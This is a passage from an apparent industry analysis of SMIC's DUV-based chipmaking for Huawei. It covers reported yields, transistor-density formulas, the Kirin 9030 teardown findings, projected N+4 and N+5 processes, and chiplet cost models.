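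Huawei reportedly sells the Kirin 9030 with 12 cores and the Kirin 9030 Pro with 14. This is consistent with selling chips that have defective cores disabled, but firms with excellent yields also sell cut-down versions to reach more buyers. Ahmad and Wagner found that the chip's middle and smallest cores could not hold their rated maximum frequencies, which they attributed to limits of heat, power or stability. This is also ambiguous evidence about yield. If the share of cut-down chips grew over time while the design stayed the same, that would be better evidence of falling yield.

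### Why TSMC's 7 nm arrived and Intel's 10 nm slipped

TSMC and Intel both had unrestricted access to DUV equipment when they made 7 nm-class chips without EUV, but their results were very different.

TSMC began volume production of N7, its first 7 nm process, in April 2018, according to TSMC's *Celebrating One Billion 7nm Chips* (2020). By August 2020 it had made more than a billion 7 nm chips for dozens of customers. N7 has a gate pitch of 57 nm and a minimum metal pitch of 40 nm. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Talks 7nm, 5nm, Yield, And Next-Gen 5G And HPC Packaging* describes the preceding 10 nm process, with a 42 nm metal pitch, as a short-lived node used largely to learn about yield. TSMC credited that experience for its fastest fall in defect density up to then. It said high volume also helped, because each additional chip is another chance to find where defects occur.

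Intel's 10 nm process belongs to the same class despite its name. In July 2015 Intel postponed its first 10 nm products from 2016 to the second half of 2017, and chief executive Brian Krzanich blamed the growing number of multi-patterning steps. In April 2018 Intel delayed volume production again, from the second half of 2018 to 2019, because yields were improving too slowly. Krzanich told investors that some features needed four, five or six patterning passes, and that Intel had aimed for 2.7 times the density of its 14 nm process. Laptops with the first high-volume 10 nm chips went on sale in the second half of 2019, about three years late.

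| | TSMC N7 | Intel 10 nm | SMIC N+3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 57 nm | 54 nm | 57 nm |
| Finest metal pitch | 40 nm | 36 nm | 32.5 nm |
| Finest metal pitch one generation earlier | 42 nm | 52 nm | 40 nm |
| Reduction in one generation | 5% | 31% | 19% |
| Patterning of the finest metal | Double | Quadruple | Quadruple |

SAQP alone does not explain the difference, because TSMC must have quadrupled lines too. N7's fins are about 33 nm apart, which is too close for a DUV scanner to produce by doubling. But fins form a regular pattern, while Intel used SAQP on metal, where each circuit needs its own cuts and connections. Intel also shrank the metal pitch by nearly a third, introduced cobalt wiring and put gate contacts directly above the transistors in the same generation. Making so many changes at once made it harder for engineers to trace each failure to its cause, and nobody outside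 Intel can say how much of the delay came from patterning.

Like TSMC, SMIC has moved through several versions of one process, making smaller changes at each step than Intel did. But like Intel's process, SMIC's N+3 uses SAQP on metal and places contacts above the transistors. Its metal pitch is tighter than Intel's, and SMIC's scanners are less accurate. SMIC also has fewer customers to learn from. Intel eventually got its process working and sold it in volume, so the precedent suggests years of low yield more than outright failure.

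Cutress reported in August 2020 that yield was better on TSMC's 5 nm process, which uses EUV, than on its previous 7 nm process. This suggests that EUV improves yield, but not all of the gain can be attributed to it because TSMC also had two more years of experience by then.

### What outsiders know about SMIC's yield

A teardown can't measure yield, because every chip in a phone has already passed its tests. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) is based on measurements of the Kirin 9030's structures, and the company's *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* also reconstructs the full mask set. Both provide physical evidence of how SMIC makes the chip. TechInsights analyst Rajesh Krishnamurthy wrote that N+3 should face "significant yield challenges", but he inferred this from its tight metal pitch and DUV multi-patterning, not from a count of good dies.

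The published yield figures for SMIC's older N+2 process come from unnamed insiders and a bank's model. They cover two of Huawei's Ascend AI processors, the 910B and the 910C, which combines two 910B dies. Reuters' sources put the yield at about 20% for the 910C and about 50% for the 910B, according to Trivium China's *Huawei plans to push Ascend 910C into mass production in 2025* (2024). Three months later, the Financial Times reported a yield of nearly 40% for Huawei's latest AI chips, up from 20% a year earlier. TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025) relays that report and Huawei's target of 60%, the industry norm for similar chips. Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable* identifies the chip as the 910C and the process as N+2. The investment bank Morgan Stanley estimated a yield of 30% for the 910B in 2025, rising to 70% by 2027, according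 to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*.

These figures are compared in the table as if each were the Poisson yield of a single 665 mm² die, the approximate size Epoch AI gives for the 910C's logic dies.

| Yield | Chip and date | Basis | Implied defects per cm² | 1.4 cm² phone chip at that density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 910C, November 2024 (Trivium China) | Unnamed sources | 0.24 | 71% |
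| 30% | 910B, 2025 (Wccftech) | Bank estimate | 0.18 | 78% |
| 40% | 910C, February 2025 (TrendForce) | Unnamed sources | 0.14 | 82% |
| 50% | 910B, November 2024 (Trivium China) | Unnamed sources | 0.10 | 86% |
| 60% | 910C, target (TrendForce) | Company goal | 0.08 | 90% |
| 70% | 910B, 2027 (Wccftech) | Bank forecast | 0.05 | 93% |

The estimates for the 910B, a single chip, were made within about a year of each other but differ by 20 percentage points, and the lower one is more recent. They may refer to different things. If half of all 910B dies work and Huawei paired them without testing, a quarter of the pairs would work, close to the 20% reported for the 910C. Huawei also put many TSMC-made dies into the 910C, so the yield of the finished product can't be read directly as the yield of SMIC's wafers. The implied defect densities would all count as good by Cutress's rule of thumb, and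 a phone chip would yield reasonably well at any of them. The AI chips' yields look so low because their dies are large.

In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) call SMIC's 7 nm-class yields poor and blame an immature process, export controls and the difficulty of making large dies. Huawei has since reduced its AI dies to about 400 mm², probably to raise yield.

The evidence for SMIC's finer process is even thinner, and neither of the claims below is a sound basis for a forecast. TrendForce's *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* (2025) repeats a claim by unnamed industry sources that SMIC's 5 nm wafers would cost up to 50% more than TSMC's and yield a third as many good dies. The claim dates from March 2025, months before the Kirin 9030 went on sale, and the process SMIC then shipped, N+3, falls short of 5 nm. A tipster on the Chinese social network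 Weibo later put the 5 nm yield at 60 to 70%, but Wccftech reports that another tipster's source said he had made it up.

### What a working die costs

The wafer cost of a good die is the cost of the wafer divided by the number of good dies on it. If the March 2025 claim were right, SMIC would pay 1.5 times as much as TSMC per wafer and get a third as many good dies, so each would cost 4.5 times as much. The true ratio could be well below that, but the effects of higher wafer cost and lower yield multiply whatever their size. A less dense process raises the cost further because the same circuit takes up more silicon.

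Whether the extra cost matters depends on the price of the product. Suppose a wafer costs $15,000 and holds 80 Ascend dies of 665 mm². At a 20% yield it gives 16 good dies at about $940 each, and at 60% it gives 48 at about $310. Morgan Stanley estimated that a 910B would cost Huawei RMB 50,000 in 2025, or about $7,000. Even at the lower yield, the silicon would be a modest part of that. The Financial Times's report that Huawei's Ascend line first became profitable at a yield near 40% is therefore plausible.

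By contrast, Patel and colleagues argued in September 2025 that small phone processors made better business sense for SMIC given its yields at the time, and that the company therefore gave only a fairly small share of its capacity to Ascend dies.

### Whether the route can pay

In July 2026 Frank Rohmund, chief executive at the German optics maker Zeiss, said that China could make 5 nm-class chips with DUV, but with complex manufacturing, low yields and higher costs. *EUV Machinery To Remain Paramount For China's Commercial Chip Rise* (Sohail, 2026) reports that he considers this viable only with large government subsidies and expects China's commercial production to stay at 7 nm. Zeiss also argued that advanced packaging can't fully replace the advantages of EUV, according to *China's EUV gap keeps semiconductor catch-up in check* (Kuo, 2026). Zeiss supplies the optics for ASML's EUV machines,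 so it benefits if chipmakers can't do without them. But the experts cited in *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) also think that further advances with DUV are unlikely to be economical, given the trade-offs in cost, yield and die size.

The usual reply is that China doesn't need the route to be profitable. James, of TechInsights, wrote in 2023 that if China wanted the chips for self-sufficiency and national security, it could ignore the profit motive and increase production. Patel and colleagues think ASML's NXT:1980 scanners can probably go beyond 7 nm-class logic if the buyer ignores or subsidises the cost of low throughput and yield. Rohmund also allows for subsidies, so the two sides mostly disagree about the goal. A process that is too expensive to compete on the world market can still supply a government that has no alternative.

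The state doesn't have to provide all the money, because Chinese firms that can't freely buy Nvidia's processors will pay more for domestic ones. Luke James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, describes SMIC as having a captive AI market. In the second quarter of 2026, SMIC's factories ran at 93.7% of capacity, its net profit nearly tripled to $479.2 million, and it raised wafer prices. Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, an article in the state-owned Global Times, reports that profit more than doubled year on year in the third quarter. These results cover the whole company, so profits from older processes could be covering losses on N+3. The AI-related demand that SMIC cited included power-management, specialty memory and controller chips, which don't need its finest process.

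The yield a chipmaker needs for profit also depends on die size. Korean experts quoted in *China's DUV Tool Jolts Chip Industry, Yield Test Looms* (2026) expect China's own immersion scanners to yield 10 to 20% at first, and consider 90% necessary for profitable mass production. A profitable Ascend line at 40% is compatible with that threshold, because a process that yields 90% on a 140 mm² phone chip yields only about 60% on a 665 mm² AI die, and AI chips sell for far more. Huawei's own yield target is also 60%.

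A subsidy can cover the cost of wasted wafers, but it can't recover the scanner time spent on them. At a 20% yield, SMIC has to process three times as many wafers as at 60% to supply the same number of chips. A state buyer with unlimited money would still run short of chips if SMIC could not obtain enough scanners or keep them running.

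## Redesigning cells to gain density, and reading density figures

When scanner time limits how many wafers a factory can process, it helps to fit more circuitry on each one. Engineers can do this without printing finer lines by rearranging transistors and wires. Chipmakers call adjusting circuit layout and manufacturing process together design-technology co-optimization. SMIC relies on it heavily, and the density figures quoted to show the company's progress depend on how they are calculated.

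### The standard cell

Designers assemble logic from standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each do one job, such as a NAND gate (a basic logic function) or a flip-flop (which stores one bit). All the cells in a row have the same height, so software can place them side by side. Each cell contains two kinds of transistor, NMOS on one side and PMOS on the other. The transistor gates run from the top of the cell to the bottom, and each normally forms one transistor of each kind.

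A cell's width is a whole number of contacted gate pitches, the distance from one gate to the next with room for an electrical contact between them. According to SemiWiki, its height is the pitch of a wiring layer called M2 multiplied by the number of M2 wires, or tracks, that fit across the cell. In SMIC's N+3 process, M2 has a pitch of 40 nm and the cell has 5.7 tracks, so it is 228 nm tall. The gate pitch is 57 nm, so each gate takes up 57 × 228 = 12,996 nm² of cell, 18% less than the 63 × 252 = 15,876 nm² in the older N+2 process.

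### Four ways to shrink a cell

The first finFET processes gave each transistor three or four fins, while N+3 gives it two. Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* compares two-fin and three-fin cells in TSMC's 5 nm process, N5. The three-fin cell is 280 nm tall and the two-fin cell is 210 nm, a quarter shorter. But two fins carry about a third less current than three fins of the same shape, so the transistor takes longer to charge the wires connected to it. SMIC makes up for some of this with taller fins, which carry more current but are fragile and harder to make evenly. Designers can also increase the current by running two gates in parallel, but that uses some of the area saved.

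TSMC offers two-fin and three-fin cells for N6, its improved 7 nm process, and designers use the three-fin cells where a circuit has to be fast. Ahmad and Wagner found only two-fin cells in the Kirin 9030, even in its fastest core. They think SMIC offers less choice because it has fewer customers and Chinese design software is more limited.

Designers can also shorten a cell by placing the contact that connects a gate to the wiring directly over the active part of the transistor. Older layouts put this contact on a stretch of gate between the NMOS and PMOS fins, where a slight misplacement does little harm. Moving the contact makes that stretch unnecessary but puts it between the source and drain contacts, through which current enters and leaves the transistor. In N+3, the centres of the source and drain contacts are only 28.5 nm from the gate's centre, so an overlay error can cause a short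 circuit. N+3 places gate contacts over the active part of the transistor and N6 does not, which probably helps explain why N+3's cell is 12 nm shorter.

Neighbouring cells in a row need insulation between them. Older processes used two dummy gates, called a double diffusion break. A single diffusion break replaces them with one narrow trench cut through the fins. This narrows a simple NAND gate from four gate pitches to three, but a large flip-flop only from 20 to 19. Intel reported a gain of about 20% when it made this change in its 10 nm process, according to SemiWiki.

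Cutting the fins makes transistors less uniform. Chipmakers stretch or squeeze the silicon in the fins to make current flow faster, and a cut releases some of that strain. A transistor next to a cut therefore behaves differently from one further away, and SMIC has to model the difference accurately enough for designers to allow for it. SMIC's N+3 and TSMC's N6 both use the single break. For N5, TSMC instead left the fins whole and permanently switched off a gate between cells. Angstronomics reports that this kept the strain more even but needed extra connections, which made the cells taller.

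Designers can also reduce the number of M2 tracks. SemiWiki proposed a 5.5-track cell as an easy way for Chinese firms to get from 7 nm to 5 nm with DUV double patterning, and also as the limit of that approach. At N5's cell height of 210 nm, six tracks require an M2 pitch of 35 nm, while 5.5 tracks allow 38 nm. N+3 moves in this direction, with 5.7 tracks compared with six in N+2.

Fewer tracks leave less room for wires. If the wires don't fit, the designer has to spread the cells apart, which wastes the density gained. SMIC eases the congestion in M1, the layer below M2, by fitting three wires for every two gates, while N6 has one wire per gate. The extra wires give designers more freedom inside the cell but make layout and patterning more complex. TSMC used the same three-to-two ratio in its 5 nm family and returned to one-to-one for N3E, a later 3 nm process.

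### What the Kirin 9030 Pro teardown found

For their June 2026 teardown, Ahmad, Wagner and their colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis photographed the die and cut thin slices through its logic and memory, some across the fins and others across the gates. They examined the slices under a transmission electron microscope. They did the same with MediaTek's Helio G99, a budget phone chip that TSMC makes on N6.

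| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacted gate pitch | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Cell height | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Fin pitch | not given | about 32 nm | 34 nm |
| Fin height relative to width | not given | 9.5 | 7.8 |
| M0 pitch (lowest metal) | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | 40 nm |
| M1 pitch | 42 nm | 38 nm | 57 nm |
| M2 pitch | 42 nm | 40 nm | 40 nm |
| M3 pitch | 44 nm | 44 nm | 40 nm |

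(Several N+2 values, and the M1 and M3 values for N6, follow from the percentage changes and ratios in the teardown.)

The team calculated a density of 113.4 million transistors per mm² for SMIC's N+3 and 107.7 million for TSMC's N6 from the cell dimensions. Tom's Hardware notes that TSMC prints several N6 layers with EUV, and calls it an indisputable achievement that SMIC reached a higher density without EUV.

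The measurements come from a handful of slices through one kind of chip. The team treats its fin dimensions as approximate because the features are only a few nanometres across. On N6 it measured an M2 pitch of 43 nm, which it attributed to sparse wiring there. Sparse wiring could also have affected the pitches measured in N+3's upper layers, and slices elsewhere on the die might have revealed other types of cell. The slices show whether a layer's spacing fits double or quadruple patterning, but not which wavelength printed it.

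The finished circuits shrank roughly as much as the cells did. The Kirin 9030's middle CPU core takes up 22% less area than the almost identically designed core in its predecessor, the Kirin 9020, which was made on N+2. The smaller cell alone would reduce the area by 18%, and better layout probably explains most of the rest. Huawei kept the die at about 140 mm² and used the space saved for a fourth middle core, two more graphics units and larger caches.

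Saleem, in *Huawei’s Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography*, gives a second-hand account of another teardown, in which TechInsights saw little improvement in N+3's fin and gate pitches and attributed the progress mainly to the wiring. This partly conflicts with Ahmad and Wagner, who put the reduction in gate pitch at 9.5%. Huawei's own density figures help settle the disagreement, but only once we work out how the company calculates them.

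### Two density formulas for one process

*A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (2026), by Tingbo He, the head of Huawei's semiconductor business, gives the formula the company uses.

density = 2 / (gate pitch × cell height)

For N+3, this is 2 / (57 nm × 228 nm) = 2 / 12,996 nm², or 154 million transistors per mm². Huawei states 155 million, and rounding in the measurements can explain the difference.

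SemiAnalysis used a formula that Intel's Mark Bohr, in *Let’s clear up the node naming mess*, proposed as a standard for the whole industry. It combines the densities of a small cell and a large one, in proportions meant to resemble a typical design:

density = 0.6 × (transistors in a NAND gate / its area) + 0.4 × (transistors in a scan flip-flop / its area)

Angstronomics gives the usual values for a process with single diffusion breaks. The NAND gate has 4 transistors in a width of 3 gate pitches, and the flip-flop has 32 in a width of 19. The calculation for N+3 then runs:

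- NAND gate: 4 / 3 = 1.33 transistors per gate pitch
- flip-flop: 32 / 19 = 1.68 transistors per gate pitch
- weighted average: 0.6 × 1.33 + 0.4 × 1.68 = 1.47
- density: 1.47 / 12,996 nm² = 113.4 million transistors per mm²

Huawei's formula counts two working transistors at every gate position, ignoring the need for insulation and spare gates. Real logic doesn't reach the resulting density, which is always 36% above the weighted figure for cells with single diffusion breaks. The formula also doesn't reflect the benefit of single breaks over double breaks. The weighted average is 1.47 transistors per gate position with single breaks and 1.24 with double breaks, but Huawei's formula uses 2 for both.

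The weighted formula comes closer than Huawei's to the density of actual chips. Apple's A14, the first chip made on N5, has 11.8 billion transistors on about 88 mm², an average of 134 million per mm². The weighted formula gives 137.6 million per mm² for N5, and Huawei's gives 187 million.

| Process | Gate pitch × cell height | Weighted formula | Huawei's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | 63 × 252 nm | 93* | 126 |
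| TSMC N6 | 57 × 240 nm | 108 | 146 |
| SMIC N+3 | 57 × 228 nm | 113 | 154 |
| TSMC N5 | 51 × 210 nm | 138 | 187 |
| Intel 18A, high-performance cells | 50 × 180 nm | 164 | 222 |
| Intel 18A, high-density cells | 50 × 160 nm | 184 | 250 |

(Densities are in millions of transistors per mm². *If N+2 also has single diffusion breaks.)

The 18A dimensions come from a list on a SemiWiki forum. The shorter cell is the denser one, so the list appears to have swapped the names of the two cell types.

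SMIC's N+3 is 18% less dense than TSMC's N5 when either formula is applied to both. Comparing Huawei's 155 million with the 138 million measured for N5 wrongly suggests that N+3 is denser, because the two figures come from different formulas. The 18% gap is consistent with TechInsights' finding that N+3 falls short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. Samsung's 4LPE, a close relative of its 5 nm process, has a weighted density of 136.5 million, almost the same as N5.

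An inflated density figure for TSMC's N5 can cause the opposite mistake, making N+3 look further behind than it is. TSMC said early on that N5 was 1.8 times as dense as its first 7 nm process. From that ratio, analysts calculated a density of 171 million transistors per mm², which would put N+3 34% behind. But TSMC had based its claim on a test layout of a particular Arm processor core, whose size designers can vary depending on the speed they want. When Angstronomics measured N5 cells in an Apple chip, the weighted formula gave a density only 1.52 times that of the first 7 nm process.

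Huawei's formula also helps with the dispute over gate pitch. In *Huawei proposes “Tau scaling law” to extend chip advances beyond Moore’s law*, Lin quotes He Tingbo as saying that raising density from 126 to 155 million took three years. The formula gives exactly 126 million for a gate pitch of 63 nm and a cell height of 252 nm. If the gate pitch had stayed at 63 nm, reaching 155 million would have required a cell height of about 205 nm, far below the 228 nm that the SemiAnalysis team measured. SMIC therefore almost certainly tightened the gate pitch.

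Both formulas leave out the memory that takes up much of a modern processor, and Bohr wanted chipmakers to report the size of their memory cells separately. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that N+3's densest memory cell occupies 0.026 µm², based on their measurement of a larger cell. The equivalent cell in TSMC's 5 nm process occupies 0.021 µm², according to SemiWiki, so N+3 is about as far behind in memory as in logic.

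Both formulas also leave out the empty space between cells. He's paper gives an area utilisation of 68% for Kirin designs. Its density figure of 238 million for Huawei's 2026 processor divides the transistors in two stacked layers by the area of one layer, so it doesn't belong in the table above.

### Why a tighter metal pitch than Intel's proves little

N+3's transistor density is 31% lower than that of Intel 18A's high-performance cells and 38% lower than that of its high-density cells, even though N+3's M0 pitch is about 10% tighter than the 36 nm in Panther Lake, which Intel makes on 18A. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* wrongly reported the tighter pitch as a 10% higher transistor density.

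M0 wires make short connections inside a cell. Their pitch doesn't appear in either density formula and affects density only through the number of wires the cell needs across its height. In N+3, M0 also has to carry power. Each cell shares a 55 nm wide power rail with the row above and another with the row below, so the rails take up 55 nm of its 228 nm height, nearly a quarter. In 18A, Intel moved the power wiring to the back of the wafer, which leaves the whole front for signals and allows shorter cells even with a looser M0 pitch.

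Intel's 18A process supports an M0 pitch of 32 nm, but Ahmad and Wagner explain that Intel chose a looser one for Panther Lake because it relied heavily on high-performance cells. SMIC had to use quadruple patterning to reach 32.5 nm, and the teardown shows some of the consequences. The M0 trenches narrow towards the bottom much more than those in M1 and M2 on the same chip. Narrow wires also have higher resistance, which slows signals.

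### Density without speed

The Kirin 9030 Pro is slow and uses a lot of power for a chip with N+3's density. Its fastest core draws 4.5 W, while Apple's efficiency core draws 1 W and is 20% faster on integer work, such as running ordinary program logic. Apple's core does about 5.4 times as much work per watt. The large core in Apple's M1, a 2020 chip made on N5, is 57% faster than Huawei's at similar power, and the large core in the M5 is 2.7 times as fast.

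SMIC's process explains only part of the gap between Huawei's core and Apple's M5. The M5 core does 60% more work per clock cycle, mainly because of its design, and its clock speed is 1.7 times higher. Ahmad and Wagner rate Huawei's core as roughly equal per cycle to Arm's Cortex-X2, a design from 2021. The effects of process and design are hard to separate because a better process also allows a better design. Apple can fit more transistors into the same area for wider cores and larger caches, and can run them at a lower voltage.

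The move from N+2 to N+3 also had uneven results. The smallest cores in the Kirin 9030 became 45% more efficient on integer work, but the middle cores became 7% less efficient because their power use rose faster than their performance. Part of the small cores' improvement came from design changes, so SMIC's process doesn't account for all of the 45%.

### What N+4 and N+5 would demand

Ahmad and Wagner also estimate how much further SMIC could shrink its cells without EUV. They derive two theoretical processes, N+4 and N+5, from the options that remain after N+3. SMIC has not announced either process.

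| | N+3, measured | N+4, estimate | N+5, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 57 nm | 54 nm | 53 nm |
| Cell height | 228 nm | 198 nm | 170 nm |
| Weighted density, million per mm² | 113.4 | 137.8 | 163.6 |
| Similar density to | TSMC N6 | TSMC N5 | Intel 18A, high-performance cells |

For N+4, SMIC would remove one of the five M0 wires that run between the power rails. At the current pitch, that saves 32.5 nm, roughly the difference between cell heights of 228 and 198 nm. To fit the transistors into the shorter cell, SMIC would also have to bring the NMOS and PMOS fins closer together, as Intel did in Intel 4 and TSMC did in its 3 nm family. Having one fewer wire would also make the connections inside each cell harder to route.

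The layers above would become harder to print. To keep 5.7 tracks in a 198 nm cell, M2 would need a pitch of about 35 nm. Double patterning would have to start from lines 70 nm apart, just below the 71.5 nm limit for a single DUV exposure, so M2 would need quadruple patterning. If SMIC kept three M1 wires for every two gates, M1 would need a pitch of 36 nm. Double patterning would then start from 72 nm, which is possible in theory but too close to the limit for production. SMIC could either use quadruple patterning for M1 as well or return to one wire per gate, at a 54 nm pitch that is easy to print but allows less routing freedom. N+4 might therefore have three metal layers that need quadruple patterning, each with its own cuts to align, compared with one in N+3.

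The gate pitch looks like less of an obstacle, since Intel reached 54 nm without EUV in its 10 nm process. Ahmad and Wagner consider each change plausible by itself, but they expect the combination to be harder than the move from N+2 to N+3 and probably to take longer. According to He Tingbo, that move took three years, and the Kirin 9030 came out in late 2025. N+4 chips before the end of 2028 would therefore be earlier than this estimate suggests.

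N+5 would depend on moving the power wiring, and some of the contacts to the transistors, to the back of the wafer. After finishing the front, the factory would have to thin the wafer from the back almost to the transistors, align new patterns to structures on the front, open the contacts and add metal. Moving the power wiring would allow the cell to shrink to 170 nm and make M2 easier to print. But M0 would relax only to about 34 nm, which is still too tight for double patterning, so SMIC would have to learn the backside steps while keeping the hardest of its existing ones. Ahmad and Wagner expect the resulting chips to cost much more than equally dense chips from the leading manufacturers.

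Gate pitch offers little beyond that, because about 48 nm has been the practical limit even with EUV. Huawei has already turned to another source of density, stacked logic, for its most expensive phone. The basic model in its Mate 90 range, launched in October 2026, still has the Kirin 9030 (Chu, 2026, *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones*). The top model has the Kirin 9050 Pro, for which Huawei claims that stacking gives 55% more density at the same process node (Li, 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test*).

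## Splitting a large processor into chiplets

Huawei builds its AI processors from smaller dies placed side by side in one package. A defect then ruins a small die instead of a whole processor, and the package can hold more silicon than a scanner can print as a single die. The processors don't use stacked logic yet.

Suppose a processor needs 8 cm² of silicon, close to the 8.58 cm² limit for one die, and the process leaves 0.3 defects per cm². The Poisson formula gives a yield of exp(−0.3 × 8) = 9% for the whole die and exp(−0.3 × 4) = 30% for each half. If the factory tests the halves and pairs only good ones, it gets 3.3 times as many working processors from the same silicon, before accounting for assembly losses and the area taken up by links between the halves. All of this gain comes from discarding bad halves before packaging, because if the factory paired them untested, both halves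 would work in only 30% × 30% = 9% of packages, the same yield as the whole die.

The gain is smaller on a process with fewer defects. At 0.14 defects per cm², the density implied by the reported 40% yield for the Ascend 910C, halving the die gives 1.75 times as many processors. The gain is also smaller when defects cluster. With the clustering factor α of 3 used earlier and 0.3 defects per cm², the yield is 17% for the full-size die and 36% for the half-size die, so halving the die gives 2.1 times as many processors.

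### Where to cut, and which process each part needs

Every wire that crosses a cut has to become a link between dies, so designers cut where little data flows. AI processors are fairly easy to divide because they consist of many copies of the same core. Two identical halves also need only one design and one set of masks. *Chiplet Actuary* points out that this requires a symmetrical layout, and that otherwise the designer needs a second, mirrored die.

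Designers can also split a processor by function. Input/output (I/O) circuits, which drive memory and network connections, benefit less from finer transistors than the computing cores do. Huawei put them on a separate die in the original Ascend 910, which had a compute die, an I/O die, four memory stacks and two blank dummy dies, according to Tom's Hardware. Its Kunpeng 930 server processor has four compute dies of about 252 mm² each and an I/O die of about 312 mm², according to a teardown reported by Wccftech. The five dies cover about 1,320 mm² in total, far more than a scanner can print as one die.

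A separate I/O die can be made on an older, cheaper process. *CATCH*, an open-source cost model (Graening, Talukdar and colleagues, 2025), assumes $0.13 per mm² for 7 nm silicon and $0.056 for 12 nm. At those prices, a 312 mm² die would cost about $41 at 7 nm and $17 at 12 nm, before yield losses. For SMIC, the saving in scanner time probably matters more, because an older process needs far fewer repeated exposures.

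Chiplets also give a company some choice of suppliers. TechInsights' *Kunpeng 920 Huawei SROCV120 And ROCV135CS Advanced Packaging Quick Look Analysis* describes two versions of an earlier Huawei server processor that contain the same dies. Factories in different countries packaged the two versions using different technologies.

### Joining the dies

| Method | What connects the dies | Advantage | Drawback |
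|---|---|---|---|
| Organic substrate | Copper wiring in the laminate base of the package | Cheap, and can be large | Coarse wiring |
| Silicon interposer | A sheet of silicon with fine wiring, under all the dies | Thousands of short, dense connections | Expensive, and hard to make large |
| Silicon bridge | A small piece of silicon buried in the substrate under the facing edges of two dies | Fine wiring only where the dies need it | More complex substrate |

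An interposer expands with heat at the same rate as the dies on it, so the solder bumps between them can be smaller and closer together than on an organic substrate, which expands at a different rate. Interposers can be made without EUV because even their fine wiring is coarse compared with a processor's lowest metal layers.

A processor can cost more to make on a cheaper substrate. Graening and colleagues compared 16-chiplet designs and found that the version on an organic substrate cost more than the one on silicon. Its link circuits were larger and carried less data, so each die needed more area for them. That extra area would add even more to the cost for a chipmaker whose logic wafers are unusually expensive.

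To make an interposer larger than the scanner's field, a factory has to stitch several exposures together, and each seam can fail. Cutting large rectangles from round wafers also wastes silicon and limits the size of the package (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026, *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects*). TSMC still plans to enlarge its packages from 5.5 times the scanner's field in 2026 to 14 times in 2028, according to Epoch AI.

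### Testing before assembly

The factory tests dies while they are still on the wafer. A machine loads patterns of ones and zeros through chains of storage circuits built into the die, runs the logic and compares the results with the expected output. More patterns catch more faults but take more machine time.

Graening and colleagues calculate the share of dies that pass as

pass rate = 1 − coverage × (1 − yield)

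where coverage is the share of faulty dies that the test catches. For the 4 cm² halves, with their 30% yield, the formula gives:

| Coverage | Dies that pass | Passing dies that work | Pairs in which both work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 100% | 30% | 9% |
| 50% | 65% | 46% | 21% |
| 95% | 34% | 90% | 80% |
| 99% | 31% | 98% | 95% |

A test that catches 95% of bad dies still misses enough to ruin a fifth of the packages, because bad dies outnumber good ones before testing. The best coverage also depends on what testing costs. Graening and colleagues simulated a processor made of sixteen 50 mm² dies on an immature process with 1 defect per cm². Total cost was lowest at 95% coverage, because further testing cost more than it saved. Coverage of 50% cost the most because so many good dies were scrapped along with bad ones.

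The order of assembly also affects how many good dies are wasted. In a chip-last process, the factory finishes the interposer before attaching any dies, so good dies aren't lost to a faulty interposer. *Chiplet Actuary* favors this order for that reason. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* also considers adding spare chiplets, which can replace one that fails.

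### A cost model and its break-even points

*Chiplet Actuary* adds up five manufacturing costs: the raw dies, the dies lost to defects, the raw package, the packages lost to defects, and the good dies lost inside failed packages. The last three make up the cost of packaging:

packaging cost = P + I × (1 / (y₁ × y₂ⁿ × y₃) − 1) + S × (1 / y₃ − 1) + G × (1 / (y₂ⁿ × y₃) − 1)

The raw package costs P, the interposer I, the substrate S and the good dies G. The interposer has a yield of y₁. Each of the n dies bonds to it successfully with probability y₂, and the interposer bonds to the substrate with probability y₃.

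In the model, splitting saves money once defects in the large die would cost more than packaging does. The table applies this rule to the 8 cm² processor, with a wafer price of $15,000 and Poisson yields. Each half is 10% larger to make room for links, the same allowance *Chiplet Actuary* uses.

| Defects per cm² | One good 8 cm² die | Two good 4.4 cm² dies | Most that packaging can add before splitting loses money |
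|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $350 | $290 | $60 |
| 0.1 | $520 | $360 | $160 |
| 0.2 | $1,160 | $560 | $600 |
| 0.3 | $2,580 | $870 | $1,710 |

At 0.3 defects per cm², splitting still triples the number of processors per wafer after the allowance for links. Bonding losses hardly change this. Good dies lost in assembly add $27 per processor if y₂ and y₃ are both 99%, and about $215 if y₂ is only 90%. But on a process with very few defects, an interposer could easily use up the $60 that splitting saves. A chipmaker with poor yields therefore has more reason to split its processors than TSMC's customers do.

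For small production runs, splitting a processor into chiplets can cost more than it saves, because each chiplet has its own fixed costs, such as design and masks. *Chiplet Actuary* estimates that splitting an 800 mm² processor at 5 nm saves money only if about two million or more are made. Using the same chiplet design twice in one processor, or in several products, avoids much of the fixed cost.

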